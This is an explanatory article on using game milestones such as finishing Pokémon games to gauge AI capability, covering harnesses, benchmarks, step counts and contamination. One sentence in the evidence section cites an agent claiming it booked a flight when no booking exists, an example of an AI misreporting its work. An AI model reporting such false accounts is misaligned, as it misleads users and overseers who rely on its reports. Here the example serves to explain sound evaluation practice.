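# Game and Skill Milestones as Measures of AI Capability

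## What is a skill milestone, and how does it differ from a benchmark?

A skill milestone is a specific, checkable feat that people use to gauge the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Examples include finishing *Pokémon Red*, a long role-playing game from 1996, and beating a grandmaster at blindfold chess, in which a player is told the moves but does not see the board. Some milestones don't involve games, such as telling two colas apart by taste. Researchers, journalists and people who bet on technology use these feats because anyone can picture success without knowing how the system works.

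### Basic terms

A milestone is a feat that a system either has or has not achieved by a given date, while a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that gives every system a score on the same scale. Finishing *Pokémon Red*, for example, is a milestone. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from a later game in the series, *Pokémon Emerald*. Every entrant plays the same opening stretch, up to the fight with the first "gym leader", and is scored on the percentage of set checkpoints it passes. Entrants that pass them all are ranked by time, then by number of actions.

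Many of the players in recent contests are language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions and reason. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT series are the best known. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model in mid-2025, but newer models have since overtaken it.

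A language model cannot press buttons itself, so to play a game it needs a harness, the software around the model that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A simple harness for *Pokémon Red* might take a screenshot, send it to the model along with the model's earlier notes, read the reply ("press A") and press A. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that testing such an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

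A run is one attempt at a game, from start to finish or failure. Anthropic's engineers call it a trial and advise several per task because a model's output varies from one to the next. The win rate is the share of runs that end in victory under stated conditions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's program for the team game *Dota 2* won 99.4% of its games against the public over four days in 2019, yet one group of humans beat it ten times in a row.

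### Why people use milestones, and what they give up

A stranger can check whether a system has reached a milestone. NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* describes a private individual's broadcasts of Gemini playing *Pokémon Blue* and Claude playing *Pokémon Red* on the video site Twitch. Viewers needed no training in statistics to see how far each had got. Anthropic's test of a good task is that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether a system passed. Finishing a video game meets that test easily. Telling two colas apart needs more care, because a machine that guesses will be right half the time, so somebody has to fix the number of cups in advance.

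A milestone also has a date and a human standard of comparison. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in May 1997, and that tells readers much more than a score of 62% on a test they have never seen, because they know roughly what a world champion is. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the 2025 post that launched a public contest called Game Arena, describes two technical problems with benchmarks. A model may simply remember answers from its training data, and as scores approach 100% the test stops separating good models from better ones. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

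The main drawback of a milestone is that it provides less information than a benchmark. A feat that a system has achieved once is a single data point, and people have long drawn too much from single data points about machines. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) pointed out such an error by Edgar Allan Poe. Poe had argued that a famous chess-playing "automaton" must have a man hidden inside, because it sometimes lost and a real machine would always win. He was right about the man, but his argument was bad, as Shannon noted, because it assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that wins occasionally. An observer cannot tell from one victory which kind of machine is playing. Google's contest allowed for this. Eight models played a knockout exhibition for the public, but the rankings were based on more than a hundred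 matches between every pair of models.

Milestones also lack a scale. In trials that Karten and colleagues ran, average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes to reach the first gym in *Pokémon Emerald*, and the best speedrunner took 18 minutes. A milestone for reaching the gym would record the same result for both. Similarly, a milestone for finishing the game would record the same failure for a system that stalls near the end and one that never leaves the first town. A benchmark measures partial progress. Anthropic reports that language models went from 40% to above 80% in a year on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair faults in real software. A single pass mark anywhere in that range would have recorded the rise as one event.

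People can turn a benchmark into a milestone, such as "first model to pass 90%." Turning a milestone into a benchmark takes more work, because someone has to set fixed rules, run many systems under them and publish all the scores, including failures.

### The four parts of a milestone claim

Anyone who claims a milestone has to state which system achieved it, what the task was, what the conditions were, and what evidence lets others verify it. Google DeepMind's match in the board game Go is a good example. Before the first game in March 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) announced that the program AlphaGo would play five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the top player of the past decade. They would play without a handicap under Chinese rules, with 7.5 points of compensation for the player who moves second. Each side would have two hours plus three 60-second countdown periods.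 The games were broadcast live. AlphaGo won 4–1, and little about the result was open to dispute except its significance.

The sentence "an AI beat Pokémon" is much less specific than this. "An AI" could mean a frontier language model, or a program trained on this one game by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. *RL Algorithm and Policy* describes a program of the latter kind for *Pokémon Red*. Part of its input is a long list of flags, taken directly from the game's memory, that record which story events have already happened. Other systems fit neither description. In September 2026 a developer announced that a system called Jev had finished *Pokémon Red* in under a week. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev is not a language model and chose its moves from a list of options, but that Claude Opus 5,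 which is a language model, coached it when it got stuck. Whether to credit Jev alone or the two together depends on what the claim is for.

"Beat Pokémon" is also ambiguous. It could mean any of many games, and published attempts cover at least *Red*, *Blue*, *Crystal* and *Emerald*. Beating one usually means reaching the Hall of Fame, the scene shown after the player defeats the last opponents, though a strict player might insist on catching every creature. The phrase could also refer to competitive battles against other players, which Karten and colleagues treat as a separate contest with its own ratings. In their 2025 competition, specialist programs dominated language models in those battles.

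Most of the difficulty with milestones comes from the conditions of play. Canaan and colleagues list ways in which these can differ between a human and a machine playing the same game. The machine may receive different input, such as exact coordinates where a person sees a picture. It may act faster or more precisely, or have practised for far longer. It may also have stored knowledge that someone else compiled, or use vastly more computing power. Humans have advantages too, chiefly common sense. A person who has never seen a game will still guess that coins are good and fire is bad. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, beat two professionals in private matches while it could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas that the game itself hides. The developers then required it to move a camera around as a human does, and it lost a live match to one of the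 same professionals. A single loss cannot prove that the camera was the cause, but the earlier wins had shown only that AlphaStar could beat professionals when it did not have to move a camera.

Reports of AI models completing Pokémon games use different units. Karten and colleagues cite 406 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro to complete *Pokémon Blue* and 6,470 steps for OpenAI's GPT-5 to finish its game. They conclude that differences in game, harness and criteria made meaningful comparison impossible.

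The last element is the evidence. A complete recording is better than a highlight reel, and either is better than the developer's word. Downing's headline about Jev rests on the developer's word. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript of a run (everything the agent wrote and did) from the outcome (the final state of the world). An agent may write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. For a game, the outcome is the state of the game itself, so a model's announcement that it has won doesn't count as evidence.

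The claim "an AI beat Pokémon" can be made more useful in one sentence: "Jev, a decision model that chooses from a list of options, reached the Hall of Fame in *Pokémon Red* in under a week with coaching from Claude Opus 5, according to its developer." This version is less exciting, but readers can see which system played, what it achieved, how long it took, what help it had, and who reported the result.

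### From chess machines to general-purpose models

Shannon's paper set the pattern for game milestones. Shannon thought chess suited a first attempt because its moves and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and its separate squares and pieces suit a digital computer. Shannon also noted that people generally believe good chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would "force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow what we mean by thinking. Perfect play was out of reach because a typical game has around 10^120 possible continuations, so Shannon proposed that a program look a few moves ahead and give each resulting position an approximate score. Deep Blue built on that idea. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the machine evaluated 200 million positions a second, lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov 4–2 in 1996,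 and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 after IBM improved its scoring of positions and hired more grandmasters as advisers. The public responded in both of the ways Shannon had described. Canaan and colleagues found one magazine article that dismissed the machine's play in the first game as mere calculation and credited it with brilliance in the second.

Learning then replaced hand-written rules. In the early 1990s the backgammon program TD-Gammon had already learned by playing against itself, and came within a point of a former world champion over 40 games. AlphaGo learned from professional games and self-play, and its win came, by Hassabis's account, a decade earlier than many had predicted. The research group AI Impacts lists what followed: AlphaZero, which in 2017 surpassed the best humans at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi after less than eight hours of training on each; programs for poker,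 *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II* in 2019; and in 2022 CICERO, which ranked in the top tenth of players on a site for the negotiation game *Diplomacy*. CICERO was partly a language model, and after it attention moved to general-purpose models not built for a particular game. By February 2026 Game Arena had added poker and the bluffing game Werewolf to chess, and Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that two Gemini models led both the chess and Werewolf tables. That September, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, a general-purpose model finished a whole puzzle game for $571 in usage costs.

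A win is evidence of different things when the player is a machine rather than a person. Deep Blue's victory showed that a team of engineers could build a machine to play chess, but it was not evidence of ability at any other task, because the machine did nothing else. Much the same was true of AlphaGo's successors. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whose critique Canaan and colleagues cite, pointed out that they could not handle even variations on their own games without further training. Observers easily miss this because they can infer broader ability from a win when the player is a person, since a Go champion can manage on a board of a different size.

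A general-purpose model that finishes a game uses skills it learned elsewhere, so it may be able to apply them to other tasks, though how well they transfer is uncertain. Karten and colleagues found almost no relation between models' results in Pokémon battles and their results on 49 standard benchmarks, which could mean that the battles measure something the benchmarks miss or only a narrow skill.

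Such a win is also harder to interpret than Deep Blue's, because it may be due partly to the work of the person who wrote the harness and partly to contamination, which occurs when the training data contains a test's answers or guides to a game. In *The Brave Wanderer*, the blogger qingze noticed that Claude Fable 5, playing a remake of *Pokémon Red*, wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game had shown it. Deep Blue also had stored knowledge, in its tables of openings and endgames, but its builders had put it there on purpose and could describe it.

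For the same reason, a claim now has to specify the kind of system. Stockfish, a specialist chess program, has played above human level for years and, as Google concedes in its post, would beat every frontier model. Playing blindfold is not an achievement for Stockfish, because it never sees a board. A blindfold win over a grandmaster is notable only if the player is a language model that has to work out the position from the moves, without help from a chess program.

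## Can an AI system finish a long role-playing game?

General-purpose language models have finished long role-playing games since May 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the Hall of Fame in *Pokémon Blue* after 813 hours. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had finished a remake of *Pokémon Red* from screen images alone. In December 2026, a much smaller model trained on thousands of hours of gameplay completed the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a modern 3D action game, in under a day. Many earlier runs failed, often stuck in a single building for weeks. These runs were broadcast live, so their failures are well documented.

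### What the game demands

In *Pokémon Red* the player leaves home with one creature, catches and trains others, and beats eight gym leaders to earn their badges. The badges give access to Victory Road, a cave full of puzzles that leads to the last five opponents. *Blue* is the same game with a slightly different set of creatures. No single action is hard, since there are only eight buttons and the game waits for the player to press one.

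These games are hard because they require many actions that depend on one another. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the player has to cross a map seen from above, win compulsory battles, find a way through mazes, and heal creatures and use items through menus. Some obstacles can be passed only with a particular move. To clear a small tree from a path, for example, the player must find the move Cut, teach it to a creature that can learn it, walk up to the tree, open the menu and select the move. If a model misses the first step, the mistake may not show until it reaches the tree hours later.

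Finishing a long role-playing game takes tens of thousands of actions. The blogger qingze reports in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that Fable 5, starting from a fresh copy of *Pokémon FireRed* (the 2004 remake of *Red*), made 1,785 decisions before winning the first of eight badges. The model pressed 3.3 buttons per decision on average, for a total of nearly 6,000 presses.

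A language model also has to work out where it is from a small, pixelated picture. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a technical write-up of Claude's play, describes Claude standing outside an ordinary house and mistaking it for a Pokémon Center, where creatures recover. It realised its error a few steps later, after it tried to go in and nothing happened. Claude also often mistook its own character for somebody else.

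Memory is another problem, because a full playthrough produces far more text than fits in a context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. Claude's context window held 200,000 tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text. The harness therefore has to discard some of the text. In qingze's harness, the model writes a summary every 20 decisions. The summary replaces everything before it except the model's own notes, which carry over unchanged. Details from the first hour that the model didn't write down will probably be lost by the tenth.

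Models differ widely in how well they keep such notes. An Anthropic post that qingze summarises compares two models after 14,000 steps. Sonnet 3.5 had accumulated 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar creatures, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders, including a list of lessons from its own failures.

The player must also ration resources. Each move works a limited number of times before the creature needs rest, and money for medicine is short. When Fable 5's strongest creature ran low after the first gym in qingze's run, the model wrote a plan to avoid all battles and tall grass, where wild creatures attack, until it reached the next Pokémon Center.

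### Victory Road

Victory Road, a cave where two successive Claude models stalled, best shows how these demands combine. The player must push a boulder onto a floor switch to open the barrier to the next puzzle. Leaving the cave resets the boulders.

The puzzle starts much earlier, in a park called the Safari Zone. A set of gold teeth lies on the ground there, and the park's warden will trade them for Strength, the move that shifts boulders. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored the teeth on its first visit, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*. It finished another large dungeon before realising it needed them, then used its notes to go back and fetch them quickly. Many earlier models would never have recovered from such an omission.

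Inside the cave, Opus 4.5 could not make out the switches and pushed boulders around blindly. It had used 230,000 steps by then, and it was still in the cave when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and the broadcast restarted from the beginning. Opus 4.6 reached the cave in about 30,000 steps. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but the later puzzles have more tiles to try, and it remained stuck for months.

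People who watched the runs disagree about the cause. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post that Julian Bradshaw edited for a friend, attributes the problem to poor vision. A commenter on the post recalls that Opus 4.6 did notice that one tile looked different from the rest and sometimes wrote that it might be a switch, but more often took it for an item or decoration. The model once made a note of what a switch looked like, which helped with the puzzles that followed until it deleted the note while tidying its files. The commenter was working partly from memory, but if this account is right, the model could see well enough and failed to infer that the one odd-looking tile was probably where the boulder should go.

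Opus 4.7 got through in May 2026. It could see the switches without using a zoom tool that the developer had just added. It still took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing one boulder to the left, even though its notes and saved screenshots both showed the switch there. It may also have been lucky. When earlier Claude models got confused in caves, they tended to escape with a move called Dig, which undid their progress. To make room in its bag, Opus 4.7 had thrown away the item that teaches Dig.

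### The record of completions

Claude 3.7 Sonnet began the public attempts in early 2025 and took roughly 35,000 actions to get near the third gym. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes a run in which Claude deliberately let all its creatures faint to get out of a cave called Mt. Moon, since the game returns a defeated player to a Pokémon Center. Claude then wrongly concluded that it had crossed the cave, so it deleted its notes on it. A more promising run got stuck in an endless loop because Claude did not realise that it had to talk to a character named Bill. Four more Claude models released that year got no further in the story.

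Gemini was the first to finish. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Blue* on 28 March 2025, and the model finished the game on 2 May. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, this was a development run, during which Zhang changed the harness. It took 813 hours and 106,505 steps. A second run began on 22 May with a fixed harness and a slightly newer version of the model. It took 406.5 hours, even though Gemini got through a difficult dungeon it had bypassed the first time.

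OpenAI's models later finished *Pokémon Red*. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that o3 took 18,184 steps and GPT-5 took 6,470. Late in 2025, models from both OpenAI and Google completed *Pokémon Crystal*, which is longer and more complex. GPT-5.1 took 9,454 steps and 108 hours, about three times as long as a person takes, and Gemini 3 Pro took about 424.5 hours.

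Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, more than a year after the first attempt. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) puts the run at about 112,000 steps over multiple months. That number is doubtful because *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* gives the same figure for the steps Opus 4.5 spent in one building, and a commenter there says Opus 4.7 needed far fewer steps than earlier models. One of the sources may have confused the two counts.

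*FireRed* followed a month later. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, states that Fable 5 beat the game with a minimal harness that supplied only raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. A time-lapse video accompanies the statement. Anthropic did not give the number of hours, steps or attempts; the figure of about 50 hours comes from Planned Obsolescence.

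| Model | Game | Date | Steps or actions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | *Red* | early 2025, not finished | about 35,000 to near the third gym | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | *Blue* | 2 May 2025 | 106,505 | 813 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | *Blue* | begun 22 May 2025 | not given | 406.5 |
| o3 | *Red* | 2025 | 18,184 | not given |
| GPT-5 | *Red* | 2025 | 6,470 | not given |
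| GPT-5.1 | *Crystal* | late 2025 | 9,454 | 108 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | *Crystal* | late 2025 | not given | about 424.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *Red* | early 2026, not finished | 230,000, stuck in Victory Road | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *Red* | 2026, not finished | about 30,000 to Victory Road | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | *Red* | May 2026 | about 112,000 (doubtful) | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | *FireRed* | June 2026 | not given | about 50 |

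The table shows the order of events, but it can't be used to rank the models, because steps aren't equal. A step is one cycle of the harness, from screenshot to reply, and how much a model can do in one reply varies. The developer of the Claude broadcasts let Opus 4.7 send longer sequences of button presses than its predecessors. One viewer suspects that Opus 4.7 made slower progress per button press than Opus 4.6. Some harnesses also find routes for the model, so one reply can move the character across a whole map.

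Measuring a run in hours has different problems. Google prefers hours in its report because they account for models that take longer over each action, but they also depend on how quickly a company's servers respond. The figure also depends on whether it counts real time or time on the game's own clock. In qingze's test, 2,000 decisions took 6 hours 45 minutes of real time, while the game's clock advanced by about 19 minutes. Planned Obsolescence describes Fable 5's run as 50 hours "of gameplay" and then compares it with the time a ten-year-old would need. That comparison makes sense only if the 50 hours are real time, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

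Counting the frames the game displays avoids this problem, because a frame is the same unit for every player. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts the frames needed to reach the first badge in *Blue*. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6-sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435. At the Game Boy's rate of roughly 60 frames a second, that is about 45 minutes for the best model and 11 for the record holder. A fourth model, Kimi K3, stalled near the start. Frame counts ignore thinking time, so deliberating for an hour before each button press doesn't worsen a model's result.

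### How Claude Opus 4.5 failed, and what later models overcame

Opus 4.5's run is the best-documented failure. The model took about 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an office tower with many floors, and then spent just over 50,000 steps inside. To progress, it needed a key card lying on the floor in a remote corner. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes the delay to Opus 4.5's fixed idea that items on the ground were worthless. The model usually failed to see them, even though the harness labelled them, and when it did see the card, it often mistook it for an irrelevant bystander. It searched the same floors for weeks before picking up the card, for no reason viewers could identify.

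Opus 4.5's visual errors and wrong assumptions made each other worse. It was especially likely to misread the screen when it thought it was near its goal, because it tended to see what it expected. While searching a hideout for a lift, it mistook a plain grey wall for one.

It also got stuck outside one gym, where it spent about four days, or some 8,000 steps, looking for a way past a tree that it could have cut down. It gave up, completed other tasks, returned more than 13,000 steps later, and found the tree almost immediately. Its persistence helped, since a person playing this badly would probably have quit.

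Its notes helped in some places and did great damage in others. In the Safari Zone, Opus 4.5 searched methodically, recorded what it found and got through in about 8,000 steps. It needed 112,000 in the mansion on Cinnabar Island, where switches open some barriers and close others. The model could not link its switch presses to the changes in the barriers, and it kept writing down false conclusions and then relying on them. The notes probably worked better in the Safari Zone because its layout never changes, so a correct note stays correct, while pressing a switch in the mansion can make a note false. Weaker models have the same trouble more severely. A small model that qingze tested wrote that all movement directions failed, and relied on that note instead of the screen for its remaining 1,800 or so turns.

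Opus 4.7 overcame much of this. It could see switches and the trees that block paths, though it didn't always realise it could cut the trees. It misread the screen less often near its goals. It also understood that other trainers start a fight when the player walks into their line of sight, and it avoided them, which no earlier Claude had managed. After losing a close match against the last opponent, it bought medicine before trying again.

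The model also changed tactics more quickly when it was stuck. This saved time within a single puzzle, but across the whole game it led the model to abandon dungeons it could have solved, travel elsewhere and come back later. For example, it left one dark tunnel to fetch a move that lights caves, which it did not need because the harness already marked the walkable tiles.

Opus 4.7 still had some weaknesses. In Silph Co., it mistook a door for a conveyor belt, could not work out how to use its key card, and left the building. It worked out how to use the card on a later visit. It also still walked into objects to test whether they were solid.

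These are the impressions of people watching broadcasts, and nobody has run the older models on the newer harness to check them. Still, they help explain the dates in the table. The post on Opus 4.7 describes the model as smarter than Opus 4.6 but not a big leap, and credits the win to a series of small improvements, the last of them in vision. Opus 4.6 had already played most of the game quickly, but one missing skill near the end kept it from finishing. The milestone therefore makes the gap between the two models look larger than their play suggests.

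Fable 5's success is harder to explain because Anthropic has published little about it. Earlier models had made almost no progress from raw screenshots alone. On VideoGameBench, which supplies only the screen, the best frontier models completed 0.48% of the games on average. qingze built a similarly bare harness to check Anthropic's account of the conditions. In it, Fable 5 won the first badge for $65.40 and was on the way to Mt. Moon when it reached the limit of 2,000 decisions. This single run covered only about an eighth of the game, but it supports Anthropic's account.

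The item name that Fable 5 wrote down too early was only one sign that it knew the story in advance. It also wrote down its rival's choice of creature before the rival made it, and it recognised a minor opponent from his opening line. qingze then gave the model *Crystal*, using the same harness. Over 763 turns and three fresh starts, it never got past Route 29, near the beginning of the game. In *FireRed*, by contrast, it had crossed the first route in both directions and run an errand between two towns by turn 278. Both trials are small, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro have finished *Crystal*, though with more help from their harnesses. Still, part of Fable 5's fluency in *FireRed* probably came from memory, since there are many guides online to that region of the Pokémon world.

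### Lumine 2 and *Cyberpunk 2077*

Pokémon suits slow AI systems because nothing happens until the player acts. Fable 5 took about 12 seconds per decision in qingze's test, which is too slow for most modern games. Playing those in real time requires a different kind of system. The most successful so far is Lumine 2, which a team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore released in December 2026.

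Its predecessor was trained on *Genshin Impact*, a fantasy game set in a large open world. *Lumine* (2025) reports that the agent completed the story of the game's first region, which takes people about five hours. The agent also completed the five-hour first chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail* without training on that game.

Zou (2026) describes Lumine 2 as the first agent to complete the main stories of modern big-budget games. It trained on more than 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games. It finished *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours and *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23. It also completed the main story of *Phantom Liberty*, a *Cyberpunk 2077* expansion that was absent from its training data. The agent had presumably trained on the main game, so the expansion was new material in a familiar setting. Lumine 2 made hours of progress in more than 30 other games, some of which it had never encountered.

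The agent's base model is Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model from Alibaba that also accepts images, according to Faisal (2026) in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*. The agent looks at the screen and sends a keyboard or mouse action five times a second. It has no access to the game's code or memory. It can draw on the last 24 seconds of play and a record of its own reasoning from the past several minutes. The agent and the game run at the same time on a single consumer graphics card.

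Lumine 2 finished the *Cyberpunk 2077* story in 23.7 hours, slightly faster than the average person, who takes about 27.3 hours according to figures Faisal cites. The comparison favors Lumine 2 a little, because people who play for pleasure have no reason to hurry. A more serious problem is that the team published no success rates or retry counts, so 23.7 hours could be a typical run or the best of many.

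The design of *Cyberpunk 2077* probably helped Lumine 2 finish a 24-hour story with only a few minutes of memory. The game lists the player's tasks and marks the next destination on the map, so a player who has forgotten everything can still find out where to go. *Pokémon Red* does neither, so a model playing it has to remember details such as a man in another town wanting his teeth back. The two completions therefore measure rather different abilities. Lumine 2 showed that it could fight, drive and find its way around a crowded three-dimensional city in real time, while the Claude and Gemini runs tested whether a model could keep track of a plan for weeks.

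They also differ in what the training contributed. Lumine 2's success shows that a small model can learn to play many games at once from enough examples, but, like Deep Blue's win, it is little evidence of ability at other tasks. Claude and Gemini are not known to have been trained on Pokémon play, although outsiders cannot rule it out. If they had no such training, they won largely by reading images, taking notes and noticing errors, skills that are useful well beyond games.

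General models have since finished other long games by writing programs, which is what they do best. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four copies of Gemini 4 defeated the Ender Dragon, the final enemy in the survival and building game *Minecraft*. The researchers gave them one instruction and an existing software library for controlling characters. The agents divided up the work themselves, wrote 2,783 programs and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes on the Easy setting. They died 605 times, about once every three minutes. They spent half the total time reaching the dragon's lair and the other half trying to win the fight.

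*World of Warcraft*, an online role-playing game, offers a closer comparison because both kinds of system have played it. Lumine 2 worked from the picture on the screen and brought a character to level 31 in 21 hours. GPT-6 Astra cleared the first area for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying, but *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) explains that the model read database files and the data that the server sent over the network, and never saw the game. Neither system has come close to exhausting the game, which has no ending.

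Lumine 2's remaining failures look similar to those in the Pokémon runs. Zou reports that handling the controls is no longer the main obstacle, and that the recurring mistakes point to weak memory and a limited ability to learn from earlier events in the same session. Opus 4.6 had much the same problem in Victory Road, where it worked out what a switch looked like and then deleted its note about it.

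## How much of a finished game is due to the model, and how much to the software around it?

No single percentage can describe the model's share of the credit, because a model cannot play without some software around it, called a harness, and the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. When tests keep the model fixed and change only the harness, scores can change a lot. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% with another.

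Software can even finish *Pokémon Red* without a language model. A comment on the April 2025 post *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* mentions PokeBotBad, a hand-written program that finished the game in 1 hour 48 minutes in February 2017. No human beat that time for almost a year. A developer could therefore put most of the solution in the harness and leave the model very little to do.

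### The parts of a harness

Karten and colleagues compare harnesses by the information they give the model, the tools they offer, the way they store memories, and the feedback the model gets on its play. *Research Notes*, by an anonymous experimenter, shows what many of these parts do, because the author added them one after another. The experimenter ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on *Pokémon Red*, starting from a basic harness by David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who runs the Claude broadcasts.

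Extra information about the game mostly makes up for poor vision. The experimenter's harness marked the screenshot with red squares where the character could not walk and cyan squares where it could. The models spent much of their time trying to walk through walls until these colors were added, and even then they sometimes treated open ground as a building and looked for its door. The harness also read the name of the current town from the game's memory and gave it to the models as text. Models without this text made up a location and acted on it. Models that had it often rejected it as wrong, until the experimenter added a stern warning that it came from the game's memory and was always right.

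The actions the software offers determine how much route-finding the model has to do. If the model can only press single buttons, it must plan every step around every obstacle. With a "walk to this place" tool, an ordinary program does that work. Claude used such a tool badly at first because it couldn't tell which square was which, so the experimenter printed coordinates on the picture. A commenter on the April 2025 post pointed out that Claude's tool in the public broadcasts reached only places on the screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get around a long wall. Gemini's tool could cross half a map, as long as Gemini had already explored the squares in between.

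Memory tools make up for the limited context window. When the experimenter let the models attach permanent labels to places on the map, they stopped forgetting where they had seen the Pokémon Center, but a wrong label could mislead a model for hundreds of actions. Boxes marking every square the model had already visited helped little until the experimenter told Claude to use them for a "depth-first search", which means following one branch to its end before trying the next. Claude then made a credible attempt at a forest maze, though it gave up just short of the exit. Memory tools also can't help if the model doesn't know what to store. The models had no sense of how long a puzzle had taken them, so they often failed to write down solutions that had taken a long time to find.

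Different kinds of advice remove different difficulties. A line in the instructions saying that doors are at the bottom of buildings saved the models from trying every wall. Many harnesses include a critic, a second copy of the model that reviews recent play and suggests a way out when the first copy is stuck. In the experimenter's tests, the critic helped more often than it hurt, but it sometimes repeated the first copy's false claims. A written guide to the game removes the most difficulty, because the model no longer has to discover what to do next.

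### Claude and Gemini in 2025

By April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had got nearly twice as far in its Pokémon game as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in its own, taking about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. People at Google promoted this as a success, although Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google's AI Studio, noted that Claude had used a different harness. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* concludes that the two runs do not show which model is better at Pokémon.

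The harnesses had a lot in common. Both supplied advice, marked-up screenshots, data from the game's memory, a notepad, a route-finder and a critic. But Gemini also received a map in text form and more detailed labels, which helped a great deal because neither model could read the screen well. Karten and colleagues list what these two harnesses, and a third that ran OpenAI's models, contained in mid-2025:

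| | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the screenshot | location, walkable squares, state of the player's creatures | location, state of the player's creatures, money, colors of squares | positions of objects, properties of squares, where the character can walk |
| Tools | route-finder, knowledge base | buttons, a small map that the model built itself | route-finder, running code, tools that the model wrote itself |
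| Memory | summaries in files, knowledge base | list of goals, notepad | notepad, map markers, "mental map" |

Joel Zhang's changes to the Gemini harness during the run also helped. On 14 April he added another copy of Gemini, instructed to search for a route by checking all the squares one step away, then two steps away, and so on. Gemini then solved a maze in a criminal hideout where it had been stuck. Zhang said that he gave no walkthroughs, and that the closest he came was telling Gemini to speak to one character twice because of a bug in the game. When a viewer asked why Gemini had done so much better than Claude, he replied, "Better framework, in my opinion."

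One commenter called the post a straw man, since nobody had presented the broadcasts as a rigorous test, and argued that getting so far with fairly light help was a success. The straw man objection is fair to Zhang, who had asked viewers not to treat his broadcast as a benchmark. But people are likely to compare two models when a chart shows them side by side. By the post's estimate, a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models.

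The experimenter's test came closer to a fair comparison, and Gemini's lead mostly disappeared. All three models usually headed for the bed or a plant in the opening room, mistaking it for the staircase, and wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real one. Gemini's vision was slightly better, while Claude was quicker to recognise that something it had written earlier was nonsense. o3 produced the best play, once walking straight to the stairs, but it also used 800 actions, at a cost of about $100, while mistaking something else for a Pokémon Center. The experimenter was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. Gemini's lead in the broadcasts might even have been due to a single tree that blocked the way, which Claude could not distinguish from the trees around it.

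These are one person's impressions from short runs, which cost about $30 per 2,000 steps. The harness also differed slightly between models. Gemini seemed to process the image reliably only when all the text was in one block, and o3 often ignored information unless it came in a user message. A harness that suits one model can handicap another, so giving every model the same software does not guarantee a fair test.

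### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues tried to solve this problem by standardizing the game, the stretch of play and the information available. In their *Pokémon Emerald* contest, the test environment supplies the picture and some facts about the player's creatures, such as level and health. It doesn't provide the state of puzzles, the items lying around or the moves creatures know. The game also keeps running while the model thinks, whereas in the Claude, GPT and Gemini broadcasts it was paused between actions.

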